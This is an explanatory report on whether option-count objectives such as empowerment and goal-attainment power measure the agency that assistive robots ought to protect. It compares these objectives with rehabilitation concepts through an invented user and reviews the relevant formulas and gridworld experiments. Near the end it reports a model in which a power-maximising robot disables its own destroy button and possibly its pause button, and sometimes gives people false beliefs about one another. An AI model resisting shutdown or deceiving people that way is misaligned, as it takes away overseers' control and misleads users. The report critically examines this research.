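# Do reachable options measure the agency that assistive AI should protect?

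## The question and the terms it needs

Assistive robots and software act alongside a person to help them do things, and their designers have to decide what counts as help. Some AI researchers propose keeping as many outcomes as possible within the person's reach, which does not require guessing what the person wants. Rehabilitation researchers, who have long measured what help does for disabled and older people, look at other things, such as which activities the person values and how tiring those activities are.

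Ruth is an invented person whose spinal cord injury, in her neck, left her unable to walk and weakened her hands. She has a power wheelchair, a robot arm in her kitchen, and an aide who comes in the mornings. The arm can run either of two control systems, called here the reach robot and the coffee robot. The reach robot opens every cupboard, gets things down from high shelves and picks them up off the floor. It gives Ruth access to about sixty things she couldn't reach before, including a fondue set and a box of spare light bulbs, though each takes her several minutes of steering. The coffee robot puts nothing new within her reach. Ruth could already make coffee with the arm's old controls, but it took half an hour, she spilled a lot, and on most days she didn't bother. With the coffee robot, it takes five minutes. Friends come by on Thursdays and she makes coffee for them, as she did every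 week before the injury.

Counting outcomes alone, the reach robot scores sixty and the coffee robot scores zero, yet Ruth might well say that the coffee robot changed her life more. Her agency is her power to act in the world on her own account. Which robot has done more for it depends on whether agency is a matter of how much she could bring about, or of the particular things she does, how much effort they take and whether she trusts herself to do them. The designers have to decide, because the robot's behavior will reflect one answer or another.

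### What an assistive agent is

In AI, an agent is a system that takes in a situation and picks actions. An assistive agent picks actions meant to help someone, and it doesn't need a body. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a language-model assistant that fills in the predictable stretches of code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. Ruth's arm is a physically assistive robot, which *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) defines as a robot that helps people through physical interaction. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2026) reports that such arms mostly come as extensions of a power wheelchair. The most widely deployed is the Kinova Jaco, a carbon-fibre arm with a three-fingered gripper. The survey *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*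 (2025) lists feeding, grooming and fetching objects among the uses of arms like it.

Researchers describe what such an agent does in terms of states and actions. A state describes everything relevant at one moment, including where the wheelchair is, what the gripper holds, whether the cupboard is open, and how much water is in the kettle. An action is one thing that Ruth or the robot can do next, such as nudging the joystick or closing the gripper. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a single state to cover both the person and the robot. The next state depends on both their actions and partly on chance, since a cup can slip.

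A state is reachable for Ruth if some course of action open to her has a chance of leading to it. Researchers often also limit the number of steps. What she can reach depends partly on the robot. If its arm will lift things down when she tells it to, she can reach the top shelf. A state can be reachable even if she would never want to be in it.

The objective is a score that designers give the agent, and the agent learns or plans to make it high over time. Anything the designers leave out has no weight of its own. For example, if an arm is scored only on how fast the coffee appears, leaving the sugar within Ruth's reach adds nothing to its score.

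### Why designers hesitate to let a robot guess

Designers seldom know what Ruth wants, so they can rarely write it into the assistant's objective. The usual method is goal inference, in which the assistant watches what the person does, estimates her goal and helps her reach it. If Ruth steers the arm towards a counter where the coffee tin and her pill box stand side by side, the robot has to guess which one she wants.

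Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe two ways a robot can fail to infer a person's goal. Its model of how people behave may be wrong, because people do not pursue their goals as neatly as the models assume. (Ruth's controls are clumsy, so a movement that looks like a change of mind may be a slip.) Or its list of candidate goals may leave out the real one, in which case more observation will not reveal it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds that people sometimes do not know their own goals, or change them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, draw on earlier arguments that human goals are also non-identifiable, meaning that the same behaviour can fit several goals equally well.

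An assistant that correctly guesses a person's goal must still decide how to help. Du and colleagues imagine a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could move the objects aside or carry the person. Both get the person to the far end, but only moving the objects lets them make the trip themselves.

Some systems ask the user what to do. In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control*, the user chooses a task by looking at a small picture attached to an object, then watches the robot and corrects it. Nanavati and colleagues note that users often want to set the goal themselves, for instance by choosing the next bite in robot-assisted feeding. But a menu includes only the tasks that somebody has put on it, and each instruction takes effort for a person who can move very little. Ruth will never specify everything, so her robot needs a rule for what to do when she hasn't given an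 instruction.

### How the WHO describes disability

Much of the vocabulary of rehabilitation comes from the International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF), which the World Health Assembly approved in 2001. The ICF describes a person's functioning at three levels. Body functions are the workings of the body's systems, such as muscle power. Activity is carrying out a task or action. Participation is "involvement in a life situation", such as work, family or community life. For Ruth, these are her grip strength, making a pot of coffee, and having her friends round on Thursdays.

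A problem at one level does not determine what happens at the next, because a person's surroundings also affect the outcome. WHO's *The ICF* (2024) illustrates this with two men who both have a spinal cord injury and difficulty walking. The transport system and the design of buildings restrict one man's employment and use of public transport. The other has no problems taking part in work, sport or leisure, with help from his family, his schooling, accessible buildings and technology. In the ICF, a robot arm counts as part of the environment, under "products and technology".

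The ICF also separates capacity from performance. Capacity is the highest level at which a person can probably do something in a standard setting, and WHO (2007) speaks of a "naked person" assessment, without devices or helpers. Performance is what the person does in their own surroundings, with any devices and helpers they use. In a clinic, without the arm, Ruth cannot lift a full kettle, so her capacity for making coffee is very low. At home on a Thursday her performance is good. When performance exceeds capacity, the person's surroundings are helping, and when it falls short, something in them is in the way.

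Neither term matches "reachable" as the AI researchers use it. Capacity excludes the robot's help. Performance includes that help but covers only what Ruth does, so it doesn't increase if she can now take down a fondue set but never does. The closest match is an optional code that WHO mentions for capacity with assistance. An AI researcher and an occupational therapist could therefore agree on every fact about the same kitchen and still disagree about which robot had helped more.

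The ICF also does not record how much any of this matters to Ruth. WHO describes a code for involvement or subjective satisfaction only as a future possibility, so rehabilitation researchers who want to know what a person values have to ask with other instruments. Some engineers have started asking users what they value too. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), which describes a home robot controlled through muscle signals, combines tasks that people with paralysis commonly want, such as drinking and opening doors, with tasks personally meaningful to the robot's main user.

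### Independence and autonomy

Every morning an aide dresses Ruth. Ruth picks the jumper, says when to start, tells the aide to put her stiff arm in first, and skips the shoes if she is staying in. She makes hardly any of the movements herself.

She therefore has almost no independence in dressing, but her autonomy is intact. *Participation and autonomy, independence in activities of daily living* (Lili, Sunnerhagen and colleagues, 2024) defines independence as the ability to perform daily activities with little or no help from others, and autonomy as the ability to choose how, when and by what means the activities happen. A person can have independence without autonomy. For example, a man in a care home may dress himself unaided, but at half past six because breakfast is at seven, and in clothes that the staff laid out the night before.

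Writers use somewhat different terms. Cardol, de Jong and Ward (2002), in *On autonomy and participation in rehabilitation*, treat both as kinds of autonomy, "decisional" for making decisions without outside restraint and "executional" for being able to act as one wishes. Lili and colleagues make a similar distinction within participation, where a person can take part in something by doing it herself or by directing others to do it. For example, Ruth is still the host on Thursday if she runs the afternoon while the aide pours.

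Disability advocates have argued strongly for this point, often using the word "independence" for it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 5* (2017), which interprets the right to live independently, says that independence means choice and control, and warns against reading the right solely as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself. The committee's model of good support is a personal assistant whom the disabled person recruits, trains and directs. Health services, however, typically put doing things without help ahead of deciding for oneself, according to *Ageing, technology, and health*.

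The difference matters in practice to a robot's designers. If a machine dressed Ruth in a fixed order at a fixed time, she would no longer need the aide, but she would lose her say over the jumper, the stiff arm and the shoes.

### Words with two meanings

Like "independence", "empowerment" has different meanings in the two fields. For many of the AI researchers, it is a quantity from information theory that measures how strongly a person's actions can affect what happens later. In disability writing, it means having control over one's own life. In *A comprehensive qualitative framework for health-related quality of life*, a study of people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an adult participant describes being able to make decisions about fundamental aspects of life as "empowering". Ruth's choice of aide is empowering in that sense but may not change the information-theoretic quantity, which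 the reach robot could raise without anyone asking Ruth anything. From here on, this report uses "empowerment" only for the information-theoretic quantity, and "option-count objective" as the broader term for any objective that rewards an assistant for the number or variety of outcomes a person can reach, whatever the person wants.

Roboticists speak of a robot's "autonomy", and Nanavati and colleagues adopt a definition of it as the extent to which a robot can sense, plan and act by itself towards a goal. More robot autonomy in this sense can easily mean less autonomy for the user. Below, "autonomy" refers only to the autonomy of persons. "Robot automation" means how much of a task the robot decides and does by itself, and "shared control" means an arrangement in which the user and software jointly set the robot's movement. Many engineering papers call this arrangement "shared autonomy".

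"Capability" is the most easily confused of these terms, because Heitzig and Potham deliberately borrowed it from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen but use it differently. They say that Sen's work inspired their measure, and they call a person's ability to attain a goal a "capability". For Sen, a capability is a real opportunity to do or be something that one has reason to value. Heitzig and Potham's robot considers any condition a human might happen to desire, whether or not the human has reason to value it. This report uses "capability" in Sen's sense and calls Heitzig and Potham's measure "goal-attainment power".

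### Three positions and where they part

The option-count view is that an assistant should widen the range of outcomes a person can bring about and leave the choice among them to her. Heitzig and Potham (2025) write in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that what matters is roughly "how many goals a human can freely choose to reach". The rehabilitation view is that help should be judged by what the person goes on to do and take part in, with most attention to the activities that matter to her. The capability view, which lies between these two, is that help should enlarge a person's real opportunities, but only those she has reason to value.

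They disagree first about value. If every reachable outcome counts equally, the fondue set matters as much as the coffee, which looks absurd to anyone who knows Ruth. The option-counter can reply that the robot does not know Ruth, that she may take up fondue next winter, and that a robot that ranks her options for her is again guessing what she wants.

They also differ in how they treat effort. Before the coffee robot came, coffee was within Ruth's reach in the sense that she could get some with half an hour of steering. A limit on the number of steps can account for the time this takes, but not for how tired she is afterwards or what else she then has no strength to do.

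The remaining disagreement is about self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can carry out a given action. Suppose Ruth once scalded her leg and now doubts that she can pour boiling water with the arm, so she never tries. A model of the arm and the kitchen will still list the coffee as reachable. An option-counter can respond by modelling how Ruth behaves instead of what the equipment allows, and Heitzig and Potham do include a model of human behaviour in their measure. But records of her behaviour would show that Ruth never pours, not whether she no longer likes coffee or is afraid of the kettle, and she would need quite different help in each case.

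## How option-count objectives are defined

To act on "keep her options open", a robot needs a formula that assigns a number to the current state. Researchers have proposed several. Their scores agree in simple cases, but in others they rank the same two robots in opposite orders, so the choice of formula partly determines what the robot will treat as help.

### Counting reachable states

The plainest formula is a count. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, study an artificial helper and the agent that it helps, which they call the leader. They define the leader's discrete choice as the number of states it can reach within n steps:

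$$DC^n(s) = \left|\,\mathrm{range}(S_n \mid s)\,\right|$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $S_n$ is the state $n$ steps later, which depends on chance and on what the leader does. The range is the set of values that $S_n$ has some chance of taking, and the bars give the size of that set. Suppose Ruth's arm has four buttons, each of which fetches one object, and nothing else in the kitchen can change. Her discrete choice is four. Taking the logarithm to base 2 converts the count into bits, which makes it comparable with the other measures. Four outcomes make two bits, and each doubling adds one.

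A count gives a state that Ruth reaches once in a thousand tries the same weight as one she reaches every time. It also breaks down when states vary continuously, since a gripper can stop at any fraction of a millimetre. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore offer a version based on entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before it happens:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero, a fair coin toss has one bit, and four equally likely outcomes have two. The leader's "entropic choice" is the entropy of its state $n$ steps ahead. This never exceeds the logarithm of the number of reachable states, and equals it only when all those states are equally likely. The helper's movements also change the state, so the helper could raise its score by wandering about. To prevent this, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate the entropy that remains once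 the helper's own actions are known.

For larger problems, they look only one step ahead and assume that different actions always lead to different states. The entropy of the next state then equals the entropy of the next action. They call this "immediate choice", and calculating it requires only the probabilities of the leader's actions.

Entropy is a doubtful measure of choice, though. It falls when a person has settled habits. If Ruth presses the coffee button 97 times in 100 and each of the other three once, her entropic choice is only 0.24 bits, although all four buttons work. Entropy also rises with randomness. If the arm ignored the buttons and fetched one of the four objects at random, her entropic choice would be the full two bits, even though she would have no choice.

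### Empowerment

An older measure avoids both problems. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a general measure of how much control an animal or robot has over its situation. Borrowing from communication theory, they treated the agent's actions as a signal sent and what its sensors later register as the signal received, possibly garbled. They chose this over counting the available actions because several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions.

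The amount that gets through is the mutual information between actions and results:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the result before we know what the agent did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know. If the buttons work and Ruth presses all four equally often, the first term is two bits and the second is zero, so the mutual information is two bits. If the arm ignores her, both terms are two bits, so the mutual information is zero.

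Mutual information still depends on how often she presses each button. Klyubin and colleagues remove this dependence by taking the highest value that any pattern of action could produce:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_n \mid s)$$

Here $a^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $p(a^n)$ is a probability distribution over such sequences. "Empowerment" means the maximum, which is known as the channel capacity. Ruth's score is now two bits however often she presses the button, so her fondness for coffee no longer lowers it. Nobody has to act according to the distribution that achieves the maximum, because it is used only in the calculation.

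*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) notes that when actions have no random effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results they can produce. When effects are random, an algorithm such as Blahut–Arimoto can compute empowerment if the sets of actions and results are finite. Du and colleagues use a robot that operates four doors to show that opening more doors doesn't always add results. Opening all four adds nothing over opening two, because one of the remaining doors is too small for the person and the other leads somewhere she can already go.

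*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject by the same three researchers, describes the quantity as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". Klyubin and colleagues count an effect only if the agent perceives it. In their example, a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but this does not add to your empowerment if you never perceive the effect. Du and colleagues use states of the world in place of sensor readings, so under their definition a robot could get credit for giving Ruth influence over things she never notices.

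### Variance as a substitute

Calculating empowerment takes too long for a robot that learns while a person is using it, so in such cases Du and colleagues use a rough substitute. They simulate a number of random action sequences from the current state, ten in their user study, and measure the variance of the end points, meaning how widely they scatter.

They then add the human term to whatever else the robot should care about:

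$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$$

$R_{\text{original}}$ covers goals such as avoiding collisions, and the weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much the person's empowerment counts relative to those goals. No principle determines the weight. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 for a software co-pilot in a spacecraft-landing game and found that 0.001 worked best. When they set the weight too high, the co-pilot tended to override the player and hover.

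The variance of the end points can fall even when the number of options rises. If Ruth's arm can stop only at the two ends of a one-metre shelf, the variance of the two positions is 2,500 square centimetres. If it can stop every ten centimetres, she has eleven positions to choose from, but the variance is only 1,000. Random drift in the arm would also scatter the end points, and the formula would include that scatter as if Ruth had caused it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes noise is the same in every state and small compared with the effects of action.

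### Effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* drops the search for the best possible pattern of action and measures the influence of what the person actually does. The authors call this "effective empowerment". Its core is again a mutual information, between the person's present action $a_t$ and a later state $s^+$:

$$I(a_t; s^+ \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s^+ \mid s_t)}\right]$$

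The top of the fraction is the probability of the later state given the action Ruth took. The bottom is the probability of that state averaged over the actions she usually takes in that situation. If pressing a button makes a cup of coffee twice as likely as it is on average, the logarithm for that outcome is one bit. The formula averages these logarithms over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, and a discount factor $\gamma$ sets the average number, which is ten when $\gamma = 0.9$. The full objective adds up these averages over time, giving less weight to later ones, so the robot has a reason to act now to increase Ruth's influence later.

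In practice, a neural network learns to score how well a later state fits the present one, both with and without the person's action as an input. The difference between the two scores estimates the logarithm in the formula, so the designers don't need a simulator. The paper also proves that, under strong assumptions, effective empowerment is linked to how well people achieve what they want.

The drawback is that the score again depends on Ruth's habits. If she presses coffee 97 times in 100, the immediate influence of her choice is 0.24 bits, as with entropic choice, and if she always pressed it, the score would be zero. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a related result for a person who pursues a goal by a fixed rule. Once the goal is given, her actions add no information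 of this kind, even if they completely determine what happens.

### Goal-attainment power

None of the formulas so far contains a goal. Heitzig and Potham put goals back in without asking the robot to guess which one the person has. They define a goal as a set of states, for example every state in which there is hot coffee on Ruth's table, whatever else is going on. For each goal $g$ on a long list, the robot works out how well Ruth would do if she were pursuing it:

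$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The value is one if Ruth already has what the goal $g$ requires, and zero if everything ends with the goal unmet. Otherwise, it is the average value of the next state $s'$, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below one. The average accounts for chance, the robot's own behaviour and a model of what Ruth does when she wants $g$. The value is a probability of success that shrinks with delay, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that is certain but three steps away scores 0.73.

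Goal-attainment power then combines all the goals:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than one, so a goal that Ruth might fail to attain counts for less than its probability. With $\zeta = 2$, a goal she attains half the time counts a quarter as much as a certain one. If she is sure to attain whichever of $k$ goals she picks, her power is $\log_2 k$, the logarithm of a plain count.

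Heitzig and Potham derive this shape from seven conditions, or axioms. In plain words:

- Power depends on how attainable the goals are and never on which goals they are. If coffee falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and fondue rises from 0.2 to 0.9, Ruth's power stays the same. They call this neutrality.
- Making any goal more attainable raises power, without sudden jumps.
- When the robot compares two situations, a goal that is equally attainable in both has no effect on which ranks higher.
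- Adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing.
- Shifting attainability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. Two goals at 0.3 and 0.7 are worth more than two at 0.5.
- Delaying every goal by the same factor does not change which of two situations ranks higher.
- If two parts of life do not affect each other, their powers add up. Four drinks and eight television channels give 32 combinations, or five bits, which is two plus three.

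The preference for reliability and the condition on delays together require an exponent above one, and the condition on separate parts of life requires the logarithm. The formula for a single goal has a weaker basis, because the axioms allow other versions of it. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

The axioms do not fix $\zeta$ either. Heitzig and Potham argue for $\zeta = 2$ from symmetry. Suppose $k$ possible outcomes each have probability $1/k$ whatever the person does. They interpret this as chance having all the power, so the score should be as far below zero as it is above zero under full control, which happens only when $\zeta = 2$. The argument does not use any evidence about how much people mind an unreliable option.

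The complete objective combines the power of several people, giving extra weight to those who have least, and adds it up over time. The robot is more likely to choose actions that score higher, but it does not always choose the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to strict maximisation because they expect the metric to miss some aspects of power.

### Four certain objects or eight uncertain ones

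Suppose robot A can fetch any of four objects and never fails. Robot B can fetch any of eight, but each attempt fails half the time, leaving Ruth with nothing. She must make exactly one attempt, and delays do not matter.

Robot B scores higher on a plain count of objects, with eight (three bits) against A's four (two bits). Discrete choice counts ending up with nothing as a ninth state, which raises B's score to 3.17 bits. If she asks for all the objects equally often, robot B leaves her with nothing half the time and with each object one time in sixteen. These outcomes have an entropy of 2.5 bits, so B also scores higher on entropic choice. Empowerment subtracts the one bit that comes from chance in whether the attempt works, which leaves B with 1.5 bits, below A's two. Goal-attainment power with $\zeta = 2$ puts B further behind, at one bit, because eight goals, each reached with probability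 one half, contribute $8 \times 0.25 = 2$, and the base-2 logarithm of two is one.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice, as a logarithm | 2 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Entropic choice, if she asks for all objects equally often | 2 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, $\zeta = 2$ | 2 bits | 1 bit |

When only the immediate result counts, effective empowerment equals empowerment in this example if Ruth asks for everything equally often. The variance substitute can't be calculated without specifying where the objects are.

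A small change to the example can make even the two measures that favour A disagree. If B succeeds seven times in ten, its empowerment is 2.1 bits, slightly more than A's, while its goal-attainment power is 1.97 bits, slightly less. Goal-attainment power also depends on the exponent, and with $\zeta = 1$, which the reliability axiom rules out, the original robots tie at two bits. Whether Ruth should prefer A depends on how badly she needs the object on the first try, which none of the formulas include.

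Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high goal-attainment power guarantees a minimum level of empowerment. If Ruth could reliably attain any of several separate goals, someone watching the kitchen could tell afterwards which one she had pursued. That information can only have reached the kitchen through her actions, so her actions must be able to carry it. High empowerment, however, does not guarantee any level of goal-attainment power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments where every outcome was a possible goal, which favours agreement. Even there, the rankings by empowerment and by the guaranteed minimum, which rises with goal-attainment power, had an average correlation of only 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

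### What designers have to supply

A robot can estimate entropic choice by watching how one state follows another, which Franzmeyer and colleagues consider the main advantage of their approach. To estimate empowerment, the robot must find the best possible pattern of action, which requires a list of everything Ruth can do and a simulator that predicts the results, even for actions she has never tried. The variance substitute also requires the simulator, but only for a few runs.

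Effective empowerment requires records of what Ruth does and what happens next. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists this requirement as one of its main limitations, because a person's actions may be hard for a robot to observe. Ruth's joystick commands are easy to log, but a glance at the aide that means "not that one" is also an action, and it will not be in the log.

Goal-attainment power needs the most inputs: a model of how the world changes, a set of possible goals, and a model of how Ruth would behave given each goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest taking the goals from general statistics about people, such as those language models learn in training, so that the robot needs no data about Ruth's own goals. They sketch a model of her behaviour that combines habit with imperfect deliberation.

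The behaviour model can change what the robot does. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who sometimes picks the wrong item, and does so more often as the menu grows. Their formula gives the highest score to a menu of about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ items, where $\beta$ measures how strongly she tends towards the item that serves her goal. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best length is 19. The reach robot's sixty objects would score 1.95 bits, and any nineteen of them would score 2.40. Empowerment assumes a user who makes no mistakes, so sixty objects always score higher than nineteen. But if the behaviour model overestimates Ruth's skill, the robot will overestimate her power. Heitzig and Potham warn of such "wishful thinking" about human behaviour.

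### What counts as a different state

Each of these measures starts from a description of the world that somebody has to write. Suppose Ruth's robot can unlock one of two cupboards and picks the one that offers more outcomes. The first holds coffee, tea and cocoa, and the second holds six identical white mugs. If the designers' software records which mug is in the gripper, the mug cupboard offers six outcomes and the drinks cupboard three, so the robot unlocks the mugs. If the software records only "a mug", the mug cupboard offers one outcome, so the robot unlocks the drinks. The designers' choice of description changes which cupboard Ruth gets, even though nothing in the kitchen or in her life has changed.

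Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that whether two actions have the same result depends on what one observes. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if one looks only at the page, but different results if one includes the feeling of the hand moving. They used the agent's own sensors to decide which differences count. Later work often leaves this choice to the designer. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a mathematical "sensor" selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control, and only those parts enter the calculation.

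A poor description can lead an assistant to block the goals of the person it is meant to help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four possible goals and three time steps. Under one robot policy, the robot blocks the goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to them. She can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are eight possibilities per step and 512 distinguishable histories over three steps, or nine bits. Under the other policy, the switches are frozen and she attains whichever goal she pursues. She can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all, so only 13 histories are possible, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore choose the first policy and block her goals.

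Goal-attainment power avoids this result because the switches serve no goal on the list. But the list is also somebody's description, and the sum depends on how it divides up the goals. The mug cupboard adds one to the sum if "have a mug" is a single goal, but six if the list names each mug separately. Heitzig and Potham recognise that such distortions can arise, since some goals come in many more variants than others. In an appendix they consider making every state a possible goal, which would remove the need for a separate list. But every setting of the seven switches would then be a goal too, and the robot would again have a reason to prefer the switches.

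### How far ahead, and whose behaviour

The time horizon determines which outcomes count. If making coffee takes the arm twelve movements and the robot looks ten steps ahead, coffee is not among Ruth's options. In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' simulations, a helper with a short horizon blocked the way to what the leader wanted, because it lay in a dead end, where few other states were in reach. With a longer horizon, the helper did not block the way. The horizon can also reverse the comparison between robots A and B. If Ruth gets two attempts, B's chance of delivering any given object rises to three quarters. Its goal-attainment power rises to 2.17 bits and overtakes A's, which is still two.

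The measures also differ in how they assume the user behaves. Suppose a software update randomly swaps the functions of Ruth's four buttons. Her empowerment does not change, because the four buttons still produce four results and an ideal user would adapt at once. Her goal-attainment power falls sharply if the robot's model predicts that she will keep using the old layout, and recovers as the model accounts for her learning the new one. Her effective empowerment would not fall at first, because her presses would still determine what the arm fetched, even if it was never what she wanted.

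## The case for helping without guessing goals, and its experiments

Suppose Ruth wants her pill box, but her robot concludes that she wants the coffee tin behind it and moves the pill box to a shelf she can't reach. She would have been better off without the robot. Researchers who favour option-count objectives worry about this kind of mistake, in which a wrong guess takes away what the person wanted. A robot that didn't guess her goal, but had a reason to keep both objects within her reach, would have left the pill box alone.

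They also want the person to act for herself. In Du and colleagues' example of a blocked hallway, a good assistant "clears a path so they can get there on their own". *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares this to how a good parent equips a child to make decisions that matter, rather than picking the best outcome in advance.

### Why open options help with most goals

Suppose a robot can unlock one of two rooms for Ruth. The first holds three objects and the second holds five others, and the robot doesn't know which of the eight she wants. If she is equally likely to want any of them, there is a five in eight chance that the object is in the second room, so the robot should unlock the second room.

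Franzmeyer and colleagues base their case on a more general version of this argument. AI safety researchers have long held that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same intermediate things, such as resources and their own survival. They usually treat this as a danger, since an AI system might seek those things at people's expense. Franzmeyer and colleagues propose instead that a helper should secure such things for the person. They suggest that the ability to reach many future states is among the most general of these things, and they cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues in support. The theorem shows that if one action leads to a set of possible futures, and another leads to a matching set plus extra ones, the second action is better for most ways of assigning value to outcomes.

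The argument is weakest where it relies on "most ways of assigning value". If the first room holds coffee, tea and bread, and the second holds five kinds of light bulb, anyone who knows people would unlock the first, even though the second offers more options. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular person. They claim that keeping options open has the best chance of helping when the helper knows nothing more.

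The proof in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has a similar limit. It shows that effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward if the assistant looks far enough ahead. But it assumes that people's possible wishes are spread evenly over all states of the world, so Ruth is as likely to want her jumper in the sink as coffee on the table. It also assumes that every state can eventually be reached, which is false once a cup has broken.

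Heitzig and Potham's robot would take its list of goals from general statistics, so nobody would have to compile a profile of Ruth's wishes, which might be wrong anyway. But the model of how she behaves can also be revealing.

### From robot laws to a single objective

Some researchers hope the same kind of objective could also make robots safe. Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics require robots not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) notes that the laws are full of hidden conflicts and loopholes, which was Asimov's point. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes using empowerment instead to get similar behaviour.

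Salge and Polani's robot considers its own empowerment, the person's empowerment, and how strongly the person's actions affect the robot. It has a reason to prevent injuries, because an injured person can do less, and to look after itself, because a broken robot can do nothing. The third quantity gives it a reason to respond when the person acts. None of this requires the robot to understand the word "harm", or any human language. Salge and Polani supported the proposal with proof-of-principle scenarios.

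Heitzig and Potham make the stronger claim that several kinds of safe behaviour, which other researchers add to a system one at a time, would follow from maximising a single measure of human power. They support this by working out what a robot would do in very simple models.

One of these models concerns mistaken commands. Suppose Ruth presses the wrong button one time in ten, and each step of delay lowers the value of reaching her goal by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, their formula puts her ability to get what she wants at 0.89. If it first asks her to confirm, this rises to 0.96, because she catches most of her mistakes. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, since that adds delay and another chance to press the wrong button. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. An empowerment objective, which ignores such mistakes, would give it no reason to ask.

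Commitments follow in a similar way. If the robot commits to bringing coffee whenever Ruth presses the left button, she can plan around that, which raises her goal-attainment power even if the robot doesn't know whether she wants coffee.

The robot's treatment of its off switch is more troubling. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot usually leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would end its help for good. It may disable the pause button too if the person would lose a lot of power while the robot was off. Ruth can do little in her kitchen without the arm, so her robot would have more reason to disable the pause button than a robot whose user hardly needed it. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a robot might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another to help them coordinate. They reply that these effects occur only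 when they increase human power overall, so it is not clear that they are undesirable, but this reply will persuade only readers who already accept their measure of power.

Heitzig also co-authored the later, more cautious paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. It does not claim that empowerment or goal-attainment power is a safe objective by itself, and it mentions further work on how an assistant could game the choice of goals on its own list.

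Heitzig and Potham ran one small learning experiment in 2025. A simulated person stood behind a locked door in a gridworld, a simple world made of squares. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the doorway so that the person could pass. They have announced a companion paper that will test the approach on a larger scale.

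### A person boxed in by blocks

Du and colleagues compared empowerment directly with goal inference, also in a gridworld. A simulated person tries to walk straight to a goal square, but heavy blocks are in the way. An assistant can slide the blocks into neighbouring empty squares. It can see the person and the blocks but not the goal.

In one setup, four blocks surrounded the person at the centre of the grid, and in the other, two blocks trapped the person in a corner. The goal-inference assistant updated the probabilities of a list of candidate goals after each of the person's moves. The empowerment assistant simulated 1,000 possible sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps. The table shows how often the person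 reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant | Person at the centre | Person in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% (2.3) | 90% (4.4) |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (2.6) | 100% (4.4) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.5) |
| Empowerment | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.2) |
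| Variance substitute | 100% (6.7) | 99% (8.8) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (1.9) | 100% (4.1) |

Goal inference worked better than empowerment when the list was short and correct. It always succeeded, and at the centre the person needed about half as many steps. With a long or wrong list, it failed in about half the trials at the centre. The step counts for those cases leave out the failures, so they make goal inference look faster than it was.

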